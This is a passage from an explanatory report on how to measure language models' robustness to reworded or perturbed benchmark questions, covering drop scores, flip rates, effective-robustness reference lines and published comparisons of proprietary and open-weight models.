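Research on language models has similar cases. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports a test of 23 models on rewritten benchmark questions. On MMLU, replacing words lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points. Larger models lost more points (the correlation between size and absolute drop was 0.84), and the paper suggests that they are less robust on this task.

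That conclusion could depend on the score. In a hypothetical example, a large model falls from 80% to 72% and a small one from 40% to 36%. The large model loses twice as many points, but both have a relative drop of 10%. If scores are measured from the 25% guessing rate, the small model loses 27% and the large one 15%. The real models may not follow this pattern, but a correlation with absolute drops can't rule it out.

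### Tracking individual answers

A model's accuracy on the original and altered questions doesn't show how many of its answers changed. If a typo causes one new error and fixes an old one, accuracy stays the same. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer differs between the original and the altered version, whether or not either answer is right. With only two versions, it equals 100% minus the consistency.

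For P, a 9-point drop could mean that 9% to 29% of answers changed. For O, the range is 9% to 89%, because O has many more wrong answers that could become right or change to other wrong answers.

Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, found two models with almost the same flip rate but different drops in accuracy. They tested small models on 300 health questions, starting each prompt with a false health claim and a warning that the evidence didn't support it. The proprietary GPT-4.1-Nano and the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B each changed about 19.5% of their answers. GPT-4.1-Nano's accuracy fell 8 points, from 66% to 58%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell 6, from 60% to 54%.

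Zhao and Yang attribute this to GPT-4.1-Nano changing more of its correct answers, while Qwen2.5-7B more often switched between wrong ones. They may be right, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. Qwen2.5-7B could have lost just as many correct answers but corrected more wrong ones. It did gain 2 points on one of the three datasets, though a 2-point difference is only six questions out of 300. Because the researchers added false information, the test measures resistance to being misled as well as stability.

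The same study included a milder change, replacing medical terms with everyday words. GPT-4.1-Nano's overall accuracy stayed at exactly 66%, but the model lost 2 points on one dataset and gained 1 on each of the others, so at least four of its answers changed.

#### More than two versions

When each question has more than two versions, researchers have to decide how strictly to define consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues required all 24 answers to match. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), a test of open models, instead calculates the share of answer pairs that match. Ten answers to one question make 45 pairs. If nine answers agree and one differs, 36 of the pairs match, so the question scores 80%, whereas the stricter rule would count it as inconsistent.

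Neither definition depends on whether the answers are right. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues consider this an advantage because they find it less than ideal to use the same numbers for both performance and robustness. Nalbandyan and colleagues say that, of two models with similar accuracy, the one that repeats the same mistakes is arguably preferable. However, consistency is of little use to a user when accuracy is low. When Nalbandyan and colleagues reran identical questions with different random seeds, Qwen2 7B had the highest consistency on two of the three datasets (95.8% and 92.5%) despite its low accuracy.

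Worst-case accuracy takes correctness into account. One of the two versions researchers use is the lowest accuracy on the whole benchmark under any single wording. On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, Nalbandyan and colleagues found that Yi-1.5 34B scored between 60.6% and 71.1%, and Llama 3 70B between 68.8% and 72.4%. The models' highest scores differed by 1.3 points and their lowest by 8.2. The lowest scores are not quite the true minimums, because the researchers had excluded a prompt that sharply lowered accuracy for every model. Romanou and colleagues also report a range alongside each average drop.

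The other version is the share of questions that a model gets right under every wording. It can be lower than the lowest accuracy under a single wording, because a model may fail on different questions each time, but it can never be higher. We can work out limits for our two models without seeing individual answers. P must have been right on both versions of at least 71% of the questions, since it missed 10% in one and 19% in the other. O was right on both versions of at most 51%. P therefore has the better worst-case accuracy, although this again reflects its higher baseline accuracy.

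This stricter measure falls as testers add more versions or runs, even if the model is no more fragile, so scores are only comparable when the models faced the same number of each. If a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly each time, independently of its other answers, it will be right in all eight of eight runs on only about 66% of questions, but right in a majority, at least five, on more than 99.9%. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), which reports eight runs after each change to a model's written reasoning, focuses on the majority rule because chance errors affect it less.

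### The trap in scoring only the questions a model got right

A seemingly sensible way to remove baseline capability from a robustness score is to ignore the questions that a model couldn't originally answer. *TrustDABench* (2026), which tests models on analysing data files, includes a score that counts how often a meaning-preserving change makes a model fail a task it originally solved. The paper says that this separates robustness "from baseline task ability".

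But some of the correct answers were lucky, and weaker models usually have more of these. Suppose P and O know the answers to some of the four-option questions and guess the rest, getting a quarter of their guesses right. To score 90%, P must know 86.7% and guess 13.3%. To score 60%, O must know 46.7% and guess 53.3%. On 1,000 questions, P therefore has about 33 lucky answers and O has about 133.

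Now suppose the altered wording only makes each model guess again. Three-quarters of the lucky answers become wrong, but just as many wrong guesses become right, so neither model's accuracy changes. P loses 25 of its 900 correct answers, or 2.8%, and O loses 100 of its 600, or 16.7%, so O looks six times as fragile.

The cause is how the questions are selected. If a tester picks the questions a model got right once, some will be ones it usually gets wrong, and it will do worse on those next time. This can happen even without multiple-choice options, whenever a model has only a moderate chance of solving a task.

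*TrustDABench* also includes the robustness accuracy drop, in which changes from wrong to right cannot offset failures. In the guessing example, this measure would give a drop of 10 points for O and 2.5 for P, even though the true drop is zero for both. The average relative drop per question has a similar bias if researchers discard the questions on which the model went from wrong to right.

A tester can avoid mistaking the loss of lucky guesses for a lack of robustness by counting answers that change from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. The most useful report would give four numbers: how many questions the model got right both times, wrong both times, right only in the original wording, and right only in the altered wording. Rerunning the original questions can also show how many answers change when the wording doesn't. However, a model set to the lowest temperature may repeat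 the same lucky guess until the wording changes, so the rerun may not reveal that it was guessing.

### Which score answers which question

A company whose customers type carelessly can choose between P and O by comparing their perturbed accuracy, without a drop score. If it has already chosen a model, it can use the absolute drop to estimate how many more wrong answers typos will cause, which is 90 per 1,000 questions.

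Growth in errors matters when employees correct the model's mistakes. A team that can only just handle P's 100 errors per 1,000 clean questions will have almost twice as much work when customers make typos. A team working with O will have less than a quarter more work, although it will still have far more errors to correct.

The relative drop is appropriate for someone who wants to know what share of a model's success would remain, with the guessing rate subtracted on a multiple-choice test. It is also convenient for combining tasks with different units, as long as no clean score is close to zero.

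A clinic that wants patients with the same symptoms to get the same advice, however they describe those symptoms, should look at both the flip rate and accuracy. If even one wrong answer could do serious harm, the share of questions answered correctly under every wording is more informative.

A researcher who wants to know whether typos make questions harder for O than for P could start with the fall in log-odds, corrected for guessing. This score relies on the assumptions of the Rasch model, so the researcher should check whether the other scores lead to the same conclusion, which they do not for P and O. To find out whether either model is more accurate on questions with typos than its clean accuracy predicts, the researcher needs to measure effective robustness instead.

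## How can a comparison allow for different starting scores?

Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats the score expected for its clean accuracy. Using it means measuring how typos affect strong and weak models instead of assuming it. Taori and colleagues developed the method for image classifiers, which suited it well because researchers had released hundreds of them and they could all be tested on the same data.

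### Fitting a reference line

Taori and colleagues measured each classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on other sets of photographs that differ from it in some way. One of these, ImageNetV2, is the set of new photographs from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

To find the normal relationship between the two scores, they used 78 standard models. These had learned only from the usual ImageNet training photographs, and their developers had made no special effort to make them robust. Taori and colleagues converted both accuracies to log-odds, because the points then lay closest to a straight line, and fitted:

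log-odds of expected accuracy = slope × log-odds of clean accuracy + constant

Converting the result back to a percentage gives the expected accuracy, and then:

effective robustness = perturbed accuracy − expected accuracy

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, whatever its clean accuracy. On ImageNetV2, the line explained nearly all the variation between the standard models (r² = 1.00 after rounding). The fit was looser (r² = 0.83) on a set of video frames whose categories matched ImageNet's less well.

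A technique can raise a model's effective robustness without doing any good, if it lowers clean accuracy a lot and perturbed accuracy a little less. Taori and colleagues therefore pair the measure with relative robustness, which is the model's perturbed accuracy minus that of the same model without the technique. One of their tests took short runs of similar video frames and scored each classifier on its worst frame. Versions of the classifier ResNet-50 trained on deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points. They were also 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary version, so a user would have been better off without the technique. Outsiders can rarely calculate relative robustness for a proprietary model, because they have no copy of it without the technique.

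### Few classifiers beat the line

The full test by Taori and colleagues covered 204 models. They count 78 standard models, 86 with a technique meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than usual. These add up to 194, and they don't explain the other 10. On new photographs, almost all the robustness techniques left models close to the line.

Even the models trained on more data gained little on ImageNetV2. A model trained on 11,000 image categories instead of the usual 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line, and one trained on a billion Instagram pictures was 1.5 points above. The most accurate model of all, which used 300 million extra images, was 1.1 points above, while another trained on the same images was 0.2 points below. A wide version of ResNet-101, one of the standard models that define the line, was 0.9 points below it, so some of the gains are not much larger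 than the ordinary scatter.

Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as one thirty-second of the usual number of photographs. Accuracy fell on both tests, but the models stayed on the line. At least in this range, more data of the same kind made a classifier more accurate but no more robust than expected for its accuracy.

Several techniques did put models well above the line on images artificially altered with noise or blur. Typos are artificial alterations too, so some techniques might beat the line on misspelled questions even though most failed to on new photographs.

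### P and O against a reference line

Suppose a tester gives many reference models the same questions as P and O, and finds that typos lower their log-odds by 0.5 at every level of clean accuracy. The table compares P and O with this line. It also includes the two hypothetical classifiers that Taori and colleagues use to explain the method.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Expected accuracy | Actual perturbed accuracy | Effective robustness (points) |
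|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 84.5% | 81% | −3.5 |
| O | 60% | 47.6% | 51% | +3.4 |
| Classifier that starts at 80% | 80% | 70.8% | 75% | +4.2 |
| Classifier that starts at 90% | 90% | 84.5% | 76% | −8.5 |

On the misspelled questions, O scores higher than its clean accuracy predicts and P scores lower, the opposite of the naive reading. P's accuracy on these questions is still 30 points higher than O's.

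This conclusion depends on the line. If the reference models had instead kept 88% of their correct answers at every level, the expected scores would be 79.2% for P and 52.8% for O, putting P 1.8 points above expectation and O 1.8 points below. A tester can settle where the line belongs by testing more models, but that wouldn't settle the choice between absolute and relative drops.

Once the line is fixed, changing the scale can change how far a model appears to be from the line, but not which side it is on. P's shortfall and O's surplus are almost equal in percentage points, but in log-odds P's shortfall is 0.25 and O's surplus is 0.13. Models near the top of the range also have less room above the line. A model with 99% clean accuracy has an expected score of 98.4%, so it can't exceed that score by more than 1.6 points, however robust it is.

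### Finding suitable reference models

Taori and colleagues knew how their standard models were trained. With language models, a tester usually can't tell whether a developer added misspelled text to the training data, even if the weights are public. Ordinary web text also contains typos, so a model may be trained on them without anyone intending it. A line through such models shows what is normal for the field. If P falls on it, P is as robust as its peers, but all of them may owe some of that robustness to the same kind of training. Zero effective robustness is therefore weak evidence that a model has no robustness mechanism.

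The reference models must also cover the range of clean accuracies in the comparison. If the best of them scores 75%, the tester has to extend the line to reach P at 90%, and small errors in the slope then matter. In the example, changing the line's slope from 1 to 0.9 while keeping it fixed at O's position lowers P's expected accuracy from 84.5% to 82.0%, which removes most of P's shortfall. Older proprietary models could fill the gap, but a line that includes them no longer shows whether P does better than open-weight models of similar skill.

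Sometimes a single line doesn't fit the trend. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while for stronger models each extra point on ImageNet went with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. They had to fit separate lines on either side of the bend. The same could happen with a language benchmark that keeps only the questions a particular model got wrong. Taori and colleagues mention SWAG, a language test filtered in this way. The best score on it was 59% at publication and 86% two months later. On a multiple-choice test, the guessing rate also bends the trend at the bottom.

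### Models that learned from different data

A clean test favours models that learned from similar material. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of clean test can therefore reverse which models look more robust. The study compared image models trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the changed test. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ImageNet was the clean test, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the clean test was made from YFCC pictures.

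In both cases, the clean test was unfamiliar to the models that looked robust. Their clean scores understated their skill, so the scores the line predicted for them on the changed test were too low.

Shi and colleagues' solution is to use a clean test for each kind of training data and to predict the changed score from both:

log-odds of expected accuracy = slope 1 × log-odds on clean test 1 + slope 2 × log-odds on clean test 2 + constant

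The researchers tried this method on 148 models trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 (a collection of tiny images) or on a mixture. The changed test was CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of similar images. With CIFAR-10 as the only clean test, the ImageNet models scored an average of 3.9 points above expectation. With both clean tests, they scored only 0.6 points above. The average prediction error also fell from 2.2 points to just under 1. The method also shrinks the apparent advantage of CLIP, a well-known model trained on captioned images, but finding the cause of any remaining advantage takes controlled experiments.

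The same problem could affect P and O. If O's developer had trained it heavily on exam questions in the benchmark's style, O's clean score would overstate its general skill. The line would then predict too high a score for O on altered questions, and O would look fragile. A second clean test in another style could show this.

But Shi and colleagues built each clean test from the models' training data, and nobody outside the company can do that for P. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) complained that private training data made like-for-like comparisons of image models difficult. A tester can still use several clean benchmarks on the same subject, written by different people. This reduces the influence of any one style, but it can't guarantee that the tests are equally familiar to both models.

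### How noisy clean scores favour the strongest models

Luck in the clean scores makes the fitted line too flat, an effect statisticians call regression dilution. Some of the reference models with the highest clean scores were partly lucky, and that luck doesn't repeat on the altered questions, so their perturbed scores are lower than their clean scores would suggest. Likewise, some of the lowest-scoring models were partly unlucky, and their perturbed scores are higher than expected. The line is therefore too low for strong models and too high for weak ones.

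If the luck in the two scores is unrelated, the estimated slope equals the true slope multiplied by the share of the variance in clean scores that reflects real differences between models. Suppose the reference models centre on 60% and their true log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of them are between 48% and 71%. On a test of 100 questions, luck adds a standard deviation of about 0.2 in log-odds. A true slope of 1 would then be estimated as 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86.

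O is at the centre, so its expected score stays at 47.6%. P's expected score falls from 84.5% to about 81%, the score P achieved. Its 3.5-point shortfall disappears only because the test of the reference models was short. With 1,000 questions, P's expected score would be about 84.1% and most of the shortfall would remain.

The effect is milder when the altered items are versions of the original questions, as they usually are, because a model that happens to know the answers to those questions benefits on both tests. Lucky guesses and random variation between runs are less likely to carry over, so they still flatten the line.

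Besides using more questions, a tester can correct for the flattening of the fitted slope by giving the reference models a second clean test of the same length and kind. The correlation between the two sets of clean scores estimates how much of the variance in those scores comes from real differences between models. Dividing the fitted slope by this correlation recovers the true slope. The method assumes that luck on the clean test is unrelated to luck on the altered test, so it overcorrects when some of the luck is shared.

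### Reference lines for language models

The largest application to language is *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, by Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022). They tested more than 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on 15 other question sets about material such as news articles, product reviews and medical papers. Their reference line ran through models that had been fully fine-tuned, meaning that further training on SQuAD had adjusted all their weights.

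As with images, most models followed the line. Architecture made no difference among fine-tuned models, and size was not strongly correlated with effective robustness. Two training methods designed to increase robustness, RXF and FreeLB, gave no noticeable improvement.

Models that answered without fine-tuning were clearly above the line, whether or not their prompts included worked examples. The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model that relied on worked examples, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on more SQuAD questions, increasing the number from 16 to 1,024, effective robustness fell.

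Awadalla and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model too specialised. Shi and colleagues' finding supports another explanation, which is less favourable to the models without fine-tuning. These models were unfamiliar with SQuAD, unlike the reference models, so their SQuAD scores may have understated their general skill. The two explanations overlap because, in both, practice on SQuAD raises a model's SQuAD score more than its scores on other tests. A second clean test could show how much of the surplus comes from familiarity.

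These results also concern transfer to new subject matter. Awadalla and colleagues deliberately left out artificial changes such as typos, so their line can't serve as a reference for P and O. The trend that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues fitted between performance and consistency can't serve as one either, because it mostly reflects differences between easy and hard datasets.

Other work suggests that testers need a separate line for each task. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that models that needed less training data to reach a given clean accuracy did better on unfamiliar data for some tasks but not for others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models from two open families, OLMo2 and OPT, on several unfamiliar datasets over the course of fine-tuning. Once the effect of performance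 on familiar data was removed, the correlation between scores on two unfamiliar datasets was positive for some pairs and negative for others, and its direction depended strongly on the model. A surplus on one altered benchmark therefore gives little reason to expect a surplus on another.

#### A line through ten recent models

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides scores for trying the method on current models. The study ran ten models as agents on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents (professional work in banking, consulting and law) and Toolathlon (work across several software applications). Each task had 12 altered versions, with information removed, added or falsified. Some of these changes make a task harder, so the test is broader than one that uses only typos and paraphrases.

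Xu and colleagues report relative drops, but we can fit a log-odds line to their ten pairs of clean and perturbed scores. On Toolathlon, the line explains about 95% of the variation in perturbed scores. The proprietary Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight Kimi-K3 both had clean scores of 32.0%, so the line predicts a perturbed score of 25.7% for each. Claude scored 28.3%, 2.6 points above the prediction, and Kimi scored 23.0%, 2.7 points below it.

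A different outcome on a single clean task could reverse either result. Each model attempted each of the 25 clean tasks only once, so a score of 32% is eight successes. If Claude had succeeded on nine, its expected score would have been 30.7%, and its surplus would have become a shortfall of 2.4 points. If Kimi had succeeded on seven, it would have been 2 points above the line. The close fit is also based on only ten models, including the two being compared with it.

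On APEX-Agents, the line explains only about half the variation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 84.0 to 80.3. Models with similar clean scores dropped by very different amounts, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to what we should expect here.

### Matching models on clean accuracy

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 had the same clean score on Toolathlon, so we could have compared them without fitting a line. Matching models by clean score is simple, and the result doesn't depend on the scale. Matching also needs no reference models, but without them the tester can't tell which of the two models is unusual.

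Two models matched on their starting score can still differ widely on other datasets, as an example from speech recognition shows. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced the Whisper model, compares it with an older system, wav2vec 2.0. Both got 2.7% of words wrong on LibriSpeech, a standard set of recordings. On other datasets, Whisper got an average of 12.8% wrong and wav2vec 2.0 got 29.3% wrong.

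But the wav2vec model had trained on LibriSpeech and Whisper had not, which is the same familiarity problem that Shi and colleagues describe. Their equal scores on LibriSpeech therefore didn't mean that the two systems were equally skilled in general. Whisper was much better on the other recordings, though the gap was smallest on a second set of LibriSpeech recordings, where the error rates were 5.2% and 6.2%.

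Xu and colleagues also found that Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the clean APEX-Agents tasks, but scored 54.1 and 36.4 respectively on the altered ones. They conclude that clean performance alone doesn't characterise robustness. With 25 tasks and one attempt at each, however, a score of 64 has a standard error of up to about 10 points, so the models may differ in baseline capability despite their equal scores. On Toolathlon, Hunyuan had the larger relative drop.

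Noise does more harm when the pairs come from groups that differ in skill. Suppose proprietary models are usually better than open-weight ones, and a tester picks one of each with the same clean score. The proprietary model's score is then more likely to be below its usual level by chance, and the open-weight model's score above. On the altered questions, both tend to return to their usual levels, so the proprietary model seems more robust. A tester can avoid this by choosing the pair on one set of clean questions, retesting both models on another clean set, and discarding the pair if the new scores differ.

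### Using a general measure of ability

A comparison can also control for a broad capability index instead of the clean score. Xu and colleagues used the Artificial Analysis index, which combines results from many tests. More capable models tended to have smaller relative drops, but the relationship was weak and, with ten models, not statistically significant on either benchmark. The two DeepSeek models were one point apart on the index, but their relative drops on APEX-Agents were 4.4% and 46.6%.

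Luck on the clean questions can't affect an index, but the index may be a poor measure of skill at the task in question. Kimi-K3 had one of the highest index values, 60, and the lowest clean score on APEX-Agents, 40.0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an index value of 52 and the highest clean score, 88.0. Xu and colleagues also had to use the best published value for each model family, because their records didn't show which setting they had tested for every model. An index is more useful alongside the clean score than in place of it.

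### Matching the tests instead of the models

Psychologists faced a similar problem when studying people with schizophrenia, who tend to do worse than others on many mental tests. When the gap was larger on one test than on another, researchers would conclude that patients had a specific weakness, called a differential deficit. Chapman and Chapman (1973), in *Problems in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficit*, objected that some tests are better than others at separating able people from less able ones. A test does this poorly if it is far too easy or too hard, or if its scores are unreliable, meaning that they would change a lot on a second attempt. A larger gap may therefore reflect how well the test separates people rather than a specific weakness in the patients.

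Their remedy was to match the tests on difficulty and reliability before comparing the groups. For language models, the two tests are the clean and altered questions. A tester could choose clean questions that a set of reference models gets right 70% of the time, and other, easier questions that the same models get right 70% of the time when the questions are misspelled. If the two sets are equally reliable and a new model does much worse on the misspelled set, general weakness does not explain the gap well.

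The drawback is that the two sets now contain different questions, so a model might do worse on the misspelled set because it knows less about those topics. The tester would therefore need many questions on similar subjects. Two sets that are equally hard for average models may also differ in difficulty for a model as strong as P.

### Choosing a reference group

A fixed pass mark needs no reference models. Feuer and colleagues call an image classifier robust if it has high clean accuracy and keeps at least 90% of it on changed photographs. By the same rule, P would just pass because it keeps exactly 90% of its baseline score, and O would fail because it keeps 85%. The rule only adds a cut-off to the relative drop, so it has the same bias towards models with high baselines. It also ignores how difficult the changes are. Three of the classifiers passed on naturally different photographs, but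 none passed on artificially altered ones.

If a tester does use reference models, the choice can change the answer a great deal. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured how much clean accuracy image classifiers lose when developers train them to resist attacks. This is the cost of robustness rather than robustness itself, but it also requires a comparison with ordinary models. Bunzel compared 186 attack-resistant classifiers with several groups. On ImageNet, the average results for 30 of them were:

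| Ordinary models used for comparison | Average difference in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Best model | −17.9 |
| Best model up to the same year | −17.8 |
| Median of the ten best | −16.7 |
| Median of all models | −9.5 |
| Same architecture | −8.5 |

The drop in score from the training looks twice as large when measured against the best ordinary model as against one with the same architecture. Bunzel attributes part of the larger drop to comparing weaker architectures with stronger ones. Comparing models with the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of the training, but outsiders can't do this for a proprietary model whose architecture is secret.

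Testers can still calculate P's effective robustness using separate reference lines fitted to all available models, to open-weight models only, and to models released in the same year as P. If P falls below every line, the choice of reference group is unlikely to be the reason. If the result differs between lines, testers should report the result for each group.

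## What have direct comparisons found?

Studies that give proprietary and open-weight models the same altered questions usually find that the proprietary models answer more of them correctly. They do not find that proprietary models consistently lose less accuracy when the questions are altered. The results depend on the type of alteration and the choice of score, and accuracy on the original questions can explain much of the remaining difference.

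### Eight models on six benchmarks

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues compared two proprietary models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, with six open-weight models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (word problems), GPQA and LogiQA (logical reasoning). They applied 15 perturbations to the prompts: six changes to words, such as deleting function words like "the", and three each of padding, additions and paraphrases. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.

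For each group, the researchers took the change that lowered a model's average score the most. Each drop in the table is the average of these four worst cases. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average largest drop (points) | Relative drop | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 2.58 | 3.3% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 5.13 | 6.9% | 0.25 |
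| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 3.57 | 4.4% | 0.22 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 6.63 | 8.4% | 0.36 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 4.60 | 6.1% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 4.23 | 6.4% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 5.72 | 8.8% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 11.45 | 26.3% | 0.49 |

Claude looks the most robust on all three scores and Llama 3.1 8B the least, but the order in between depends on the score. Llama 3.3 70B is third by points lost, fourth by relative drop and second by log-odds. GPT-5 is fifth by points lost and relative drop, and sixth by log-odds.

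Qwen 3 32B had the highest clean score, and even Qwen 3 4B scored higher than GPT-5, so the proprietary models had no baseline advantage in this comparison. GPT-5 may have scored lower partly because Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal internal reasoning, which they say makes its results a lower bound.

We can use the six open-weight models as a reference group and fit a log-odds line to their clean and perturbed scores. For a model with Claude's clean score, the line predicts a perturbed score of 74.4%. Claude scored 76.1%, which is 1.6 points higher, and GPT-5 scored 0.3 points above its prediction. The open-weight models range from 2.4 points below the line to 2.9 above it, so neither proprietary model stands out. However, six models from two families make a weak reference group, and Llama 3.1 8B has a large influence on the slope because its clean score is much lower than the others.

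#### Padding makes most of the difference

Claude's lead comes mainly from one group of changes. The table shows the largest percentage-point drop in each group for five of the models.

| Model | Changes to words | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
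| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Claude's and Qwen 3 8B's clean scores are only 0.14 points apart, so we can compare their drops directly. Qwen lost 4 points more on average, almost entirely because of quotation marks. Putting five of them at each end of the prompt lowered Qwen's score by 16.5 points and Claude's by 1.9. Without the padding group, the average drops would be 3.4 points for Qwen and 2.8 for Claude.

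Padding is also the only group in which both proprietary models lost less than all six open-weight ones. GPT-5 started below Qwen 3 4B but ended above it when the prompts had extra quotation marks (73.2% against 68.5%), so it was more robust to them than Qwen 3 4B however the loss is measured.

Random runs of spaces produced a crossover in the other direction, with Claude falling from 78.6% to 72.2% and Qwen 3 4B only from 75.7% to 73.2%. Claude lost the fewest percentage points from changes to words overall, but its log-odds fell by 0.35, compared with 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.30 for Llama 3.1 70B.

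GPT-5 scored about the same with padding as without, but every other change lowered its score by at least 3.5 points. Even with just spaces added around punctuation, its score dropped 3.7 points, while no other model lost more than 1.1. GPT-5 may really be sensitive to anything that alters or adds to the wording. But the mildest changes all lowered its score by roughly 4 points, which could also mean that some setting differed between batches of runs.

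Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so they can't separate the effect of a perturbation from variation between runs. They estimated uncertainty by resampling the six benchmarks, and the 95% intervals for the effect of changing words are wide: 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude, 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5 and 3.2 to 15.6 for Qwen 3 32B. They tested all the models on the same benchmarks, so a direct comparison of two models may be more certain than these overlapping intervals suggest.

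Prompt format also affects robustness. Typos lowered Qwen 3 32B's score by 7.5 points when the prompt had no worked examples and by 18.3 points when it included them.

The format of the answer can matter even more. Romanou and colleagues also tested two open-weight models on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Changes to words reduced Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the broken spacing into their code, which then failed to run even where the logic was right. The researchers did not run this test on Claude or GPT-5.

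A single perturbation changes the ranking in 63% of cases, but this figure covers only the six open-weight models, so it doesn't show how often a proprietary and an open-weight model would swap places. Such swaps do occur in the published averages. For example, Qwen 3 32B led Claude by almost 3 points on clean questions but trailed it by 0.4 points when the questions had typos.

#### Separating hard questions from unstable ones

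Romanou and colleagues also measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. They record each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and split the variance of these numbers into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

The variance between questions is how much a model's average score across all versions of a question differs from one question to the next. It is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The variance within a question is zero if the model is right on every version or wrong on every version. If it is right on three-quarters of them, the variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19.

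The brittleness score is the variance within questions divided by the total variance. It was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the proprietary ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so random variation in the answers also counts as brittleness, and they describe the result as an upper bound.

This score still depends on baseline capability. Suppose each question has two versions and 10% of a model's results change between them, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The variance within questions is then 0.025, whatever the model's accuracy. For a model with 90% accuracy, the total variance is 0.09 and the brittleness score is 28%. For a model with 60% accuracy, the total variance is 0.24 and the score is only 10%. The more accurate model looks almost three times as brittle, even though the same share of results changed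 for both.

The researchers also calculated brittleness for each benchmark. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half the variance came from the wording. They suggest that many models are already similarly competent on these benchmarks, so the models differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. This is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is very hard, so unstable guesses could produce the same result there.

#### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

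In a separate test, Romanou and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before answering. Across the six benchmarks, typos, deleted function words and extra spaces lowered accuracy from 93.02% to 90.64% with step-by-step reasoning, and from 92.00% to 89.21% without it. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop from 2.79 points to 2.38, a small but statistically significant improvement.

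Most of that improvement disappears on other scales. The log-odds fell by 0.32 with reasoning and 0.33 without it, and errors grew by 34% and 35%, respectively. Reasoning made Claude more accurate on both clean and altered questions, and its higher accuracy on the clean questions is enough to explain nearly all of the smaller drop.

Claude's clean accuracy was 92% in this test and 78.6% in the main results. One reason is that the researchers left out questions in this test when their software couldn't find an answer in Claude's output. They also appear to have pooled all the questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight. In the main results, the same three changes lowered Claude's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points, nearly twice as much as in this test, but the fall in log-odds was slightly smaller, at 0.28. Measured in points, the same model can look almost twice as fragile in one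 analysis as in another because its clean score is lower.

### Replacing the correct answer

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, used a much harsher alteration. They replaced the correct option in each multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice, to test whether models reason about the options or recognise an answer they have seen before. Having to reject every other option may also make the questions harder, so a drop in score doesn't measure robustness alone.

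The results cover 16 models, five of them proprietary. The models answered 13,346 MMLU questions in English and Spanish, as well as a private set of Spanish university entrance questions in both languages. The instructions told them to give only the letter of the answer. These are some of the results for MMLU in English:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Altered accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
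| o3-mini (proprietary) | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o (proprietary) | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (proprietary) | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (proprietary) | 66% | 9% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (open-weight) | 72% | 60% | 17% |
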